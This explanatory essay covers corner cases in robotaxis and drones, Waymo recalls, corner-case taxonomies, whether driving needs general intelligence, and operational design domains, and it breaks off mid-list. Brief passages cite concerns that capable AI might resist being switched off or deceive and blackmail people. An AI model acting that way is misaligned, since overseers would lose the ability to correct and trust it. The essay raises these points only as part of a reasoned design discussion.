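# Handling corner cases in vehicles and drones: multi-purpose versus general-purpose autonomous agents

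## What corner cases are and which kinds of machine face them

Self-driving vehicles and drones steer themselves through streets or airspace with little or no human help. Each does one job in a limited setting, such as a robotaxi carrying passengers around a city or a delivery drone taking parcels from a depot to a doorstep. Even so, they keep encountering rare situations that their designers did not plan for, called corner cases or edge cases. A builder can respond by giving the machine more skills for its one job or by putting a large general AI model on board. These approaches differ considerably in price and in how well anyone can predict what the machine will do.

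When a police officer standing in a junction waves a driverless car through a red light, the car's software has to detect the person, the uniform and the movement of the arms. It then has to infer that this is an officer and not a pedestrian greeting a friend, that the gesture is meant for this car and not the van beside it, and that the gesture overrides the signal. Finally, it has to decide whether to go, how fast, along which path, and what to do if the officer raises a palm when the car is halfway across. A rule to stop at red gives the wrong answer here, and a rule to obey anyone who waves would be worse. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan asks what happens if the person waving isn't an officer, or if the car loses sight of the officer.

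Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has worked on this for years. Digital Trends described a sped-up company video from 2019 in which a test car in Tempe, Arizona, reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out, stops, identifies the officer in the middle, and then waits or moves according to the officer's hand signals. The dead lights made the problem easier because they cued the car to follow the officer, which a working red light does not do. On 20 November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, in part because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This failure is the reverse of the red-light scene, because the officer wants the car to wait and it goes. Police officials in Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco have also told PERF, a research organisation for US police leaders,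 that driverless vehicles do not always respond properly when officers direct traffic. Waymo's test car could follow hand signals in at least one video in 2019, but the skill was still not reliable enough seven years later.

### From sensors to steering

A self-driving car runs the same loop many times a second.

1. Sensing. Cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed from radio echoes) and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect data. Software turns the data into a description of the surroundings: a van here, a cyclist there, a kerb, a red light.
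2. Prediction. For each thing that moves, the software estimates where it will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible futures with a probability for each.
3. Planning. The software compares possible paths for the car itself, weighing safety, traffic law, progress and comfort, and picks one.
4. Control. The chosen path becomes a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. By then the sensors have fresh data, and the loop starts over.

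Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one neural network that produces a path almost directly from camera images. The network does the same work, but errors are harder to trace to a particular step.

The waving officer can cause a failure at any of the steps. If the vision software labels the officer "pedestrian", the prediction software will wrongly forecast that this pedestrian is about to cross, and the car will wait. If the software recognises the officer and the gesture but the planner never lets the car pass a red light, the car will also wait. The two failures look the same from outside the car but need different repairs.

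A drone runs the same loop, but it moves in three dimensions, wind pushes it off its path, and the air has no kerbs or lane markings to follow. Every gram of sensor or computer reduces its payload or flight time. A car that cannot interpret its surroundings can usually stop, whereas a hovering drone drains its battery and a fixed-wing drone cannot hover at all. What a drone encounters also depends on its job. A delivery drone spends most of its flight in open air and meets people, dogs and washing lines mainly at the end, while an inspection drone works within metres of a bridge or power line throughout. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a search drone to illustrate a goal with competing parts, since the drone must cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards.

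How much of a corner case a machine must handle alone depends on whether a person is watching. The engineering body SAE International sorts vehicles into six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, and *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) describes each of them. Levels 2 and 4 show the difference between a supervised car and a driverless one. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but a driver must watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over. At level 4, which includes robotaxis, nobody in the vehicle has to watch as long as it stays inside its operational design domain, the stated roads, speeds, weather or airspace in which it may operate. Level 5 would remove those conditions. If a police officer is waving traffic through, the driver of a level 2 car can deal with it, but a robotaxi has to respond by itself, even if it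 does so by asking a remote person for help.

### What counts as a corner case

A corner case is a rare situation within a system's operational design domain that its makers did not build or train it to handle well. This definition excludes three other kinds of problem.

In a corner case, every part of the machine works as intended but the design itself falls short. Kognic's *Edge Cases in Autonomous Driving*, a vendor's guide, describes this as a system working exactly as designed in a scenario the design does not account for. A hardware fault, such as a dead camera, is different because the machine no longer matches its design. Safety engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that come from shortcomings in the design, which it terms functional insufficiencies.

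A situation outside the operational design domain differs from a corner case because it may be perfectly ordinary. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if a police detour leads onto a highway where it may not drive. The boundary of the domain can also move quickly. On 6 November 2026, when Waymo's service still included freeways, one of its cars on Interstate 280 in California came up to a "traffic break", in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic while someone clears debris. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated, and fell back into line after the officers closed the gap. Later that month, Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then took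 its fleet off freeways nationwide. A police traffic break on a freeway was therefore a corner case at the start of November and outside the domain by the end of it, although the cars had not been taught to handle it. Shrinking the domain is a quick way to remove corner cases, but it also removes some of the trips the cars can make.

A car that misjudges a gap in traffic on a dry afternoon, after training on thousands of such gaps, has made an ordinary mistake, and the remedy is to improve a skill it already has. The line between ordinary mistakes and corner cases is blurry because rarity comes in degrees. Hogan notes that officers who direct traffic by hand are not all that uncommon. One driver may meet them a few times a year, while a fleet of several thousand cars probably meets them every day. Engineers use the term "long tail" for a large number of situation types that are individually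 rare but collectively common.

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte et al., 2019) proposed a more exact definition: a corner case exists when there is a "non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". A sofa that slides off the van ahead meets all three conditions, but a sofa on the pavement does not, because its location isn't relevant. In the paper's detector, one module labels the objects in the image, another predicts the next image, and a third checks whether the prediction failed for a relevant object in a relevant location. The paper reported only preliminary, qualitative results, since hardly any labelled recordings of corner cases existed to test the detector on.

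Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, start from the training data instead. Let *P* be the distribution of the examples in the training set, *x* a new sensor reading and *y* its correct label. The reading is a corner case if and only if

*P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0,

which means that the training set holds practically nothing like it. Two versions follow. In a semantic corner case the picture as a whole is familiar but contains something new, so that *P*(*y*) ≈ 0. In a covariate corner case the things are familiar and the conditions are not, so that *P*(*x*) ≈ 0 while *P*(*y*) > 0. For a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images with no bad weather and no aeroplanes, an aeroplane on the road is the first kind and fog is the second.

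Schmidt and colleagues point out that, under this definition, a situation stops being a corner case once developers add it to the training data. Whether something is a corner case therefore depends on the machine as much as on the street. Snow is one for a car trained in Phoenix but not for a car trained in Oslo. But the definition covers only perception, one sensor reading at a time. A training set may include many police officers, so that neither *x* nor *y* is rare, and the car may still drive off against an officer's signal because the difficulty is in interpreting the gesture. Schmidt and colleagues accept that some cases depend on context outside the single reading, such as slowing down near parked cars because a child might run out. Training on a situation also doesn't guarantee that the machine will handle it well. For a whole vehicle, the looser wording at the top works better.

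### The usual classes

Most later work builds on the classification in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen et al., 2021). The paper orders corner cases by how hard they are to detect in theory, and gives road examples detailed enough to stage and film.

Some corner cases involve an unfamiliar object, such as a bear in a residential street. Others involve a familiar object in an odd place, such as a tree that fell across the road in a storm or traffic cones around an oil spill that is no longer visible.

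Odd combinations are harder because each element is familiar. Breitenstein and colleagues give the example of a demonstration that fills a city street, where the software has encountered people before but never so many at once. People who test these systems say they lack such cases. In a survey for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about 59% of responses mentioned too little variety in the available corner cases, and one respondent asked for a scenario in which a car driving fast at night in heavy fog suddenly meets a black animal. *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) describes a real combination in Los Angeles in late November 2025, when a robotaxi reached a street that police vehicles had blocked, turned into one that was open to other traffic, and drove its passenger through an intersection where officers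 were making a high-risk arrest. The blocked street, the open street and the police cars are each routine on their own.

The last class is odd behaviour over time, which a single image cannot reveal. Breitenstein and colleagues describe a person who steps into the road from behind a construction trailer. The rolling version of the California traffic break also belongs here, because it takes several seconds of video to see that a patrol car with its lights on is weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back.

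Their scheme also has two lower levels, one for changes in the general surroundings (snow, or left-hand traffic after the Channel Tunnel) and one for disturbances in the image itself (low sun, a leaf on the windscreen). The second level includes dead pixels in a fallen camera, which are a hardware fault by the definition above. In *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021), Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues extended the classes from cameras to radar and lidar, added one for cases that arise from the learning method itself, and complained that the field lacked consistent terms. The field still lacks them, but the classes have lasted. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a test set for planning software, describes corner cases in much the same way.

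Schmidt and colleagues object that such classes of corner cases rest on examples that people find difficult. Breitenstein and colleagues, for instance, list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, while BMW and Daimler have sold systems that drive the car only in traffic jams. The objection seems right. The classes work well as a checklist of what could go wrong, but they cannot be used to predict which items a particular machine will fail on.

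### Narrow, multi-purpose and general-purpose

Machines that face corner cases differ in how much they can do. A narrow system has one fixed function, such as detecting traffic lights. A multi-purpose agent has many skills, all chosen for one job in a stated setting. A general-purpose agent can take on open-ended tasks, including ones its makers never listed. "Multi-purpose" is a working term here, not an established category, and "agent" is hardly better established. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two definitions. OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", fits a robotaxi. Anthropic's requires a language model that directs its own work, which excludes most vehicles on the road.

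The best-known published scale is in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that can match people at most mental tasks. The scale separates performance (how well a system does a task compared with skilled adults) from generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). It has only two categories of generality. "Narrow" covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper classifies even a level 5 self-driving car, one that could drive anywhere, as narrow, whereas Dong and colleagues hold that level 5 would require a general AI system.

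The narrow column covers too much to be useful to a vehicle builder, since it groups a lane-keeping aid with a robotaxi. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle column, "broad", but defines it as a set of tasks across multiple domains, so driving, which is one domain, doesn't fit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale suits vehicles better. It runs from G.0 (no ability in any domain) to G.5 (every human cognitive task), and its third step, G.2, is mastery of a closely related set of tasks with a common structure. They rate a Waymo car G.2 because it handles the set of tasks that driving requires. They rate the Go program AlphaGo G.1 and the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools such as a web browser, G.3.

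They also rate the same systems on other dimensions. The Waymo car scores higher than the chatbot on autonomy, the same on goal complexity, and lower only on generality. So a machine can do a hard job on its own, with real consequences, and still be good at nothing else.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a simpler test, which counts a system as domain-specific if it can't be switched to a different domain without being redesigned. The chess computer Deep Blue can't be taught to sort mail by demonstration, while an average person can become a cook, a driver or a babysitter with some teaching. By Yampolskiy's account, no machine could switch domains without a redesign when he proposed the test. Some chatbot agents now can, at least for work on a screen, where the same agent can answer a tax question and then write a computer program.

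| | Lane-keeping aid | Robotaxi | Chatbot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working term | Narrow system | Multi-purpose agent | General-purpose agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.1 | G.2 | G.3 |
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow | Narrow | General |
| Changes domain without redesign? | No | No | Yes, on a screen |

Neither published scale includes the lane-keeping aid, so the ratings in its column are inferred from the definitions of the levels. The chatbot ratings are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models can do far more.

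A weakness of Yampolskiy's test is that it is unclear whether retraining counts as "redesign". This matters for foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers first train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. A vision-language model is a foundation model that takes in images and text and answers in text. Given the camera view of the junction, it could reply that an officer is waving the car on. A vision-language-action model goes further and outputs a movement, such as a path to drive.

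A robotaxi built around a general model can fail the domain test even though the model itself passes. The vehicle only turns a destination into steering, throttle and brake commands, while the model might have been able to write a sonnet or fill in a tax return before it was adapted to driving. Such a robotaxi can therefore belong in the same column of the table as one assembled from dozens of narrow parts, and passengers could not tell the two apart.

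## Deciding how much generality the job needs

How much generality a vehicle needs depends on its job, and many people have suspected that driving without a human driver requires full generality. kraemahz (2022) asked whether it does in *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI is a major topic. The term "AGI-complete", adapted from computer science, describes a job that a machine could do only if it could also do everything else a person can.

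People usually state only parts of the case for this view. Put together, the parts make four premises and a conclusion.

1. Roads produce situations that nobody listed in advance.
2. A driver can resolve some of these only with knowledge from outside driving.
3. Only a general intelligence has that knowledge.
4. The vehicle must resolve such situations alone and at once.

Therefore a vehicle that drives without supervision needs general intelligence.

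The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. The claims about unlisted situations and outside knowledge hold up fairly well, but the claim that only a general intelligence has that knowledge does not, at least as worded.

### Premise 1: roads produce situations nobody listed

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023) that nobody could list every strange thing a car may meet, because the real world is too complicated and messy. His examples included a driverless car stuck in concrete and a Tesla that ran into a parked jet. Kraemahz lists sinkholes, landslides and crumbling road edges, as well as people who deliberately box the car in, throw paint at its cameras, or pose as road workers to steal its cargo. The commenter Viliam added cardboard silhouettes that the software would mistake for people.

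The deliberate cases support the premise most strongly, because even a complete list of cases would not stay complete. Once people learn how a fleet reacts, they can invent new situations to exploit it. Viliam pointed out that a trick not worth using against human drivers may be worth using against cars that always stop.

Rare situations also matter more than their frequency suggests. Average drivers in the US and the EU cause about one death per 100 million miles, according to *Complex self-driving behaviors emerging from affordance competition in layered control architectures* (Da Lio, Cherubini and colleagues, late 2022). If a car met some situation once in ten million miles and killed someone each time, that situation alone would make it ten times as deadly as the average driver.

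But a machine can respond well to a situation that nobody listed, and Da Lio and colleagues built a simulated driver to show how. At each moment it weighs a few possible courses, such as staying in the lane or moving left. For each course *i* it builds a map of values *Q*ᵢ(*r*₀, *j*₀), where *r*₀ is a steering command and *j*₀ a command to speed up or slow down. The value is the best reward the agent can expect if it starts that course with those two commands. The predicted paths of other road users suppress the parts of the map that lead to a collision. The agent then merges the maps,

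*Q*(*r*₀, *j*₀) = maxᵢ *w*ᵢ*Q*ᵢ(*r*₀, *j*₀),

and looks for the commands with the highest value. Designers can set the weights *w*ᵢ to favour, say, legal manoeuvres.

In one scene, the light turns green for the car while a pedestrian crosses against a red light. The pedestrian's predicted path suppresses every command that would move the car forward, so the car waits, even though nobody wrote a rule about jaywalkers. In the same scene, a conventional driving program sets off on green and brakes when the pedestrian is about to enter its lane.

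So there can be endless situations that call for only a few useful responses. This is true even of Marcus's own example. In a 2016 interview that he quotes in the article, he said that a person who has hardly ever seen a parade sees a lot of people and decides to stop and wait a while. A car needs to know very little about parades to do the same.

But stopping isn't always right. In another simulated scene, the lane is 25 metres wide, a vehicle stands still far ahead, and other cars follow closely on both sides. The conventional program would stop behind the stationary vehicle, which Da Lio and colleagues consider dangerous because nobody would expect it. Their agent first aims to pass on the right, abandons that as the car on that side closes in, slows down, and then follows the left-hand car round the obstacle. They compared the agent with one conventional program in six simulated scenes,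 and they call their evidence anecdotal. It shows that some unlisted situations need no general intelligence, but not that this is true of all of them.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, calls the work of handling the remainder a "march of nines" (interview in Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, October 2025). A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and one that works 99% of the time has its second. Each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold and takes about the same amount of work. Karpathy guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

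Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025) reported Karpathy's warning in June of that year, and in the October interview he said that self-driving cars were "nowhere near done". But he describes the remaining work as a long stretch of engineering, and he doesn't imply that the car will at some point have to become generally intelligent to reach the next nine of reliability.

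### Premise 2: some situations need knowledge from outside driving

Da Lio and colleagues describe a street scene in which the minivan ahead has an open door, and its load could fall onto the road. A state-of-the-art segmentation network, which assigns a class to every part of the image, labels the minivan "vehicle", like all the other vehicles. The planning software therefore receives no information about the danger, even though it is visible in the image.

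Da Lio and colleagues argue that adding a class for vehicles with loose loads would mean considerable work retraining the network and would still not be enough. An internet search turns up many kinds of hanging loads, some of which call for urgent action while others pose little danger. The new class would cover them all, so a programmer would have few clues for deciding what the car should do about each. Human drivers cope because they know that unsecured things slide when a van brakes and that a ladder does more damage than a duvet, neither of which people learn from driving.

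The researcher Eric Drexler (2019) gives a similar case in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Children who chase balls are rare on roads and common on playgrounds, so a model that has learned only from roads may not represent them well. Some of the outside knowledge is local and social. ChristianKl, another commenter on kraemahz's post, passed on an example from a woman who grew up in Karachi. She said that drivers waiting at a red light on a quiet road pull away if a motorcycle tries to stop beside them, because the rider may be a mugger.

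One objection is that a car often doesn't need this understanding. It could keep a longer gap behind any vehicle with an unusual outline, which would deal with most loose loads whether or not the software had a concept of a load. A commenter called quanticle made the related point that humans don't handle deliberate interference especially well either, such as someone standing in front of a car just to delay the driver. Quanticle suggested designing the car to "do the human thing", because the rules people follow differ from the written ones.

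A rule of thumb works for many cases, but it treats harmless and dangerous variants alike. A large fleet would therefore hang back from thousands of vehicles carrying well-secured mattresses for each one whose mattress is about to come off. Somebody also has to think of the rule first, which again requires a list of anticipated cases.

The simulated driver of Da Lio and colleagues shows the same limit. None of its six scenes includes an open door or a loose load, and the agent avoids obstacles by predicting their paths, but a load that hasn't moved yet has no path to predict. Pedestrians who stand still raise the same difficulty, and the team had to train a cautious approach speed for them separately. Their agent, as described, therefore has no means of handling the example that best supports the premise.

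### Premise 3: only a general intelligence has that knowledge

This premise conflates how much a machine knows with how many kinds of task it attempts. Drexler separates the two using the example of machine translation. A perfect translator would need to know about human motives, sport, chemistry and much else, because people write about all of it, but it would still only turn one string of text into another. Limiting its task doesn't require limiting its knowledge. Drexler expects the same of other jobs, including driving.

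The example belongs to Drexler's larger proposal, comprehensive AI services, in which many systems together do what people imagine a single general agent doing. Each system has a bounded task, meaning one with a limited scope and an end. Some writers on AI risk worry that a capable machine would gather resources or resist being switched off, since both help with almost any long-term goal. Drexler answers that for a task like translating one sentence, doing either would be wasted effort. A taxi ride is bounded in much the same way, since it covers one trip and ends at the destination. To handle the child with the ball, he suggests building the driver out of parts trained elsewhere, so that its model of how people behave can draw on far more than road recordings.

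In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) instead treats AGI as a combination of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Existing systems, he writes, can have one or two of these without the rest, and some are "autonomous but limited in scope". A robotaxi fits that description. His "generality" covers both knowledge and tasks, so for a vehicle it helps to separate the two, as Drexler does.

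| | What it knows about | What it takes on | Acts without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system | Almost anything people write about | Translating text | No |
| Robotaxi trained only on driving | Roads and traffic | Driving in its domain | Yes |
| Robotaxi with a general model on board | Almost anything | Driving in its domain | Yes |
| Chatbot agent | Almost anything | Whatever the user asks | Partly |

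The loose load calls for a wider entry in the first column. It calls for no change in the other two.

Aguirre also gives the best reply to Drexler. A chess program may make unpredictable moves, but it will only play chess. A general-purpose model is also unpredictable in the scope and kinds of its behaviour, because training on data from many tasks gives it abilities that its makers neither planned nor knew about. A builder who wants only the model's knowledge may get some of these abilities too.

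The comparison with translation is also weaker for vehicles. A vehicle that can output only a path has a task as well bounded as translation, but one bad path can kill, whereas someone usually has time to notice a bad translation. Bounding the task usefully limits what the machine can do, but the machine may still do it badly.

In the 2016 interview, Marcus complained that people reason with common sense while driving systems are "just memorizing things". Later, in a New York Times article excerpted as *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, he named Waymo's driving systems among the specialised systems that won't deceive or blackmail anyone, because "their operating parameters are much narrower". These views are compatible, because he wants more reasoning about the world inside a machine with a narrow range of action. This doesn't mean he would put a large language model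 in the car, since he thinks such models, like the cars, depend too much on what happened to be in the data.

### Premise 4: the vehicle must resolve them alone and at once

The need to decide at once weakens the case for general intelligence. As ChristianKl wrote in a comment on kraemahz's post, a car only has to make the kinds of decisions that people make in a few seconds. Those decisions exclude most uses of general intelligence, such as planning a career or running a company.

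The premise that the vehicle is "alone" is often false, since a robotaxi can usually stop and ask a person for help. Karpathy told the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies have not really removed the human but "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". Remote help depends on a connection and a safe place to wait. Marcus mentions ten cars that lost contact with their control centre in 2023 and stalled in the middle of a busy street. On a fast road, a car behind the open minivan may have two or three seconds if the load starts to slide, which is too little time for a remote person to help, so the car is alone. If the same minivan were parked outside a shop, the car could stop and ask for help.

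### Between narrow and general

The argument supports the modest claim that an unsupervised vehicle needs broad knowledge within one job and the ability to apply it to variants nobody listed. It doesn't need the stronger claim that only a general intelligence will do. Da Lio and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion. They blame many corner cases on narrow AI, but add that nobody wants a car that does anything besides drive, so a driving system may never fully count as AGI. They place advanced driving systems at an "intermediate point" between narrow AI and AGI.

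In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet describes that intermediate region more exactly. He distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to cope with what the designer did not foresee. He argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that the result is little guide to what the system will do elsewhere. He then sets out degrees of generalisation.

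- A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position has none, because nothing can surprise it.
- Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar kind, such as unseen photographs for a program that tells cats from dogs.
- Broad generalisation covers situations that the makers could not have foreseen, across one area of activity.
- Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks in areas not known beforehand. In 2019, Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

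"On the Measure of Intelligence" places a level 5 car under broad generalisation, alongside a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It also distinguishes situations that are new to the developers from those that are new only to the machine. A car that passes a thousand corner cases its developers already knew about has shown skill, but it may or may not cope with one they didn't anticipate.

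Chollet accepts that measuring skill is adequate when the task as first specified is all that anyone wants. A shuttle on a fixed loop at walking pace comes close to meeting this condition, while a level 5 car is about as far from it as driving gets. The generality a vehicle needs therefore grows with its operational design domain, so whether driving needs general intelligence depends on the kind of driving.

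In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine with human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) could surely drive a car, so AGI should take at least as long to arrive as driverless cars. Chris Urmson, who used to run Google's self-driving project, expected those to spread over 30 to 50 years. When a reader agreed that the lack of AGI was holding up self-driving cars, Brooks replied that he had not said that, and that he was "not so sure" level 5 needs full AGI.

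Events since then have made the lower bound harder to defend. General models do a very wide range of work on a screen, while no car yet drives everywhere. One can say that these models are not generally intelligent because they can't drive, but that makes Brooks's claim true by definition. Morris and colleagues instead measure generality on non-physical tasks, and by that measure driving is not a lower bound. Either way, a machine can know a great deal about the world and still lack what a driver needs, including quick reactions and a very low failure rate.

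Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, comes closest to saying that driving needs the whole of AI. Information Age reproduced his tweet of 3 July 2021, in which he wrote that generalised self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI" and that "Nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality." His reason, in Fox Business' *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, is that the road system suits "biological neural nets with optical imagers", meaning brains with eyes. Gizmodo reports that he said a car will handle the vast majority of situations and then meet "something very odd".

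Musk's phrase "a large part" means less than all, and "real-world" suggests seeing and moving more than paperwork. His forecasts deserve little trust, and Brooks quotes a list of missed ones that begins with "complete autonomy" by 2017. His admission that self-driving is hard is more credible because he has cars to sell, although it also helped to excuse a late product.

### Will general systems take over anyway?

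Builders might end up with general systems even for jobs that don't need them. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, an essay posted to the same forum, argues that they will. It defines a goal-complete AI as one that takes any goal as its input and outputs actions that effectively steer the future towards it. The essay draws an analogy with computer chips. The arcade game Breakout ran on a circuit board built only for that game. Soon afterwards, nearly every device held a general chip that could run any program, plus one program for its particular job. The essay notes that an electric toothbrush now has much the same architecture as the Apollo guidance computer. By analogy, a future car would contain a general goal-pursuing engine and an instruction to drive.

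Some commenters doubted the definition because the "no free lunch" theorem implies that no method beats random action when averaged over every conceivable goal. The essay's author replied that the idea requires only better-than-random success across a broad range of goals, as with humans. That seems fair, but it makes goal-completeness a matter of degree, whereas a chip either can run any program or cannot.

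A computer engineer who had worked on everything from microcontrollers to AI accelerators raised a more practical objection. General chips won because they were cheap and extremely reliable, so the extra computation did no harm. Where parts are less reliable, engineers use fewer of them, since every added step is another chance to fail. As Aguirre notes in another context, if each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ, so twenty steps at 97% each all succeed only about half the time. Steps that check earlier ones improve the odds. The engineer thought the AI of the day was too unreliable to control anything important.

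The engineer also complained that general systems are hard to debug. A common kind of driving software evaluates the scene frame by frame and carries over only a little structured data, such as the estimated speeds of other vehicles. After a crash, engineers can inspect those inputs. A general system that thinks over time also has all its thoughts in progress as inputs, and nobody can tell which of them mattered. The engineer wrote that the only option left is to "send the AI to driving school" and have it practise the scenario in which it crashed.

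The essay counters that software on a general chip is often easier to get right than a special circuit, and easier to equip with checks on itself. It therefore predicts that a goal-complete driver would be at least as reliable as a narrow one and would drive better. Improvement in general models has made this prediction more plausible. That improvement does less to answer the complaint about debugging, because investigators can't necessarily trace the failures of a more capable system.

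The analogy with chips also doesn't fully support the essay's argument. A microwave oven may contain a general-purpose chip, but the oven itself isn't general-purpose, because the maker loads one program and the owner can't load another. The engineer expected developers to do the same with AI and "lower a general AI back to a narrow AI" by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it), restricting its inputs and freezing its weights. On an autonomous car project, the engineer's team had added a microcontroller that ended the model's control of the vehicle under certain conditions.

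Some evidence from another field suggests that general models will not inevitably displace specialised ones. The AI researcher Yann LeCun (2026) says that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, though he reports a hope that more generic models will come. Proteins are very different from traffic, so this example has little other bearing on vehicles. Vehicle developers will probably use general models to build specialised driving systems.

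### From waiting for a general model to installing one

When kraemahz and Da Lio and colleagues wrote in 2022, the four premises implied that a builder could only narrow the domain and wait, because driving needed broad knowledge of the world and no machine could apply that knowledge to a street scene. Now a vision-language model can take in a picture of the minivan and answer a question about what might fall out of it. Companies sell access to such models, and some can be downloaded.

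A builder has to decide whether to put a general-purpose model in the vehicle and what role to give it. The model could drive, or it could advise a smaller system that drives. It could also stay at the developer's office and label recordings to train a small on-board network to spot loose loads, without that network needing the general model's unrelated knowledge. All three options draw on the same broad knowledge, but they differ in how much of the general model runs on board. A model that can predict what might fall out of a van does not necessarily brake correctly for it every time, so the choice needs test results as well as arguments.

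### A checklist for one job

A builder can work through these questions for each difficult situation in the intended domain.

1. Can the domain shrink to exclude it? If the lost trips are few, no new ability is needed.
2. Does the right response depend only on where things are and how they will move? If so, good detection and prediction will do, as with the pedestrian who crosses on red.
3. If it depends on what things are or mean, can someone write the variants down? A handful of police hand signals is a skill to train. Hanging loads have no end of variants and call for broad knowledge.
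4. How many seconds are there, and is it safe to stop? With time, a signal and a safe place to wait, the knowledge can sit outside the vehicle. Otherwise it has to be on board.
5. Does the job ever require the machine to take on a new kind of task? For a taxi or a delivery drone the answer is almost always no, and the builder should then fix the goal and restrict the outputs, however much the model knows.
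6. After a crash, will someone have to explain what the machine did? The more that depends on the explanation, the stronger the case for the least general system that passed the earlier questions.

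## Listing the required skills and seeing what the list misses

A builder can ask those six questions only about situations that somebody has already named. Builders usually name them by writing down the operational design domain and listing the skills the car needs in each part of it. The list is short for a small domain. Two of Waymo's recalls show how a car can have every skill on such a list and still fail on an ordinary street.

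### Writing the domain down

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the six levels of automation, also defines the operational design domain, which can include limits on roads, speeds, weather, time of day and the kinds of traffic present. Under the standard, makers should state the domain together with the level, because "level 4" means little on its own. J3016 sets no minimum for the domain, so a company whose shuttle could only circle one car park in dry weather could truthfully call it level 4.

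ISO 34503, from 2023, sets a fixed structure for describing the operational design domain, with conditions sorted into scenery (roads, junctions, structures), environmental conditions (weather, light, radio connection) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). The structure is meant to let a tester decide whether a given scene lies inside the domain. This requires measurable limits, such as millimetres of rain an hour rather than "light rain".

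ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for design shortcomings, requires developers to search for scenes in which a fault-free system would still be dangerous, and to change the design or restrict its use where the risk is too high. They then have to test the system on the dangerous scenes they know about, look for ones they don't, and keep monitoring the system after release. The standard also distinguishes shortcomings of performance, such as a camera that can't see through fog, from shortcomings of specification, in which the car does what its designers specified but they specified the wrong thing, so more camera data would not help.

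Here is a domain for an invented robotaxi that keeps to city streets with speed limits below 40 mph. The figures are only illustrations.

| Part of the domain | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Paved city streets with limits below 40 mph, with their junctions and kerbs | Freeways, ramps, faster streets, dirt roads |
| Own speed | Up to 35 mph | Anything faster |
| Weather | Dry, or rain up to 8 mm an hour, with at least 150 m visibility | Heavier rain, snow, ice, thick fog |
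| Light | Day, dusk, and night on lit streets | Night on unlit streets |
| Other road users | Cars, lorries, buses, school buses, emergency vehicles, cyclists, people on foot | Trams |

Not every exclusion in the right-hand column is reliable. The company can exclude trams by keeping its cars off streets with tram tracks. It can't exclude horses or objects that fall off lorries this way, because they can turn up on any street on the map. A domain restricts where and when the car drives, so it limits the car's exposure to other people's behaviour only as far as that behaviour depends on place and time.

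### From the domain to ten skills

The builder turns the table into a list of skills by asking, for each entry, what the car must notice and what it must then do. J3016 calls this part of driving "object and event detection and response". For the school bus entry, the car must notice the bus, its flashing red lights and its extended stop arm, then stop and stay stopped until the lights go off and the arm folds back. Some of the detail comes from the law. In Texas, a driver who stops for the bus but sets off too early breaks the same rule as one who never stopped. Other skills on the list come from the car's job. A taxi, for example, must be able to pull in at a kerb.

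A short version for the invented robotaxi might read:

1. Follow a lane at a safe speed and distance.
2. Obey traffic lights and signs.
3. Give way at junctions.
4. Give way to cyclists and people on foot.
5. Change lanes and pass stopped vehicles.
6. Stop for a loading school bus and stay stopped.
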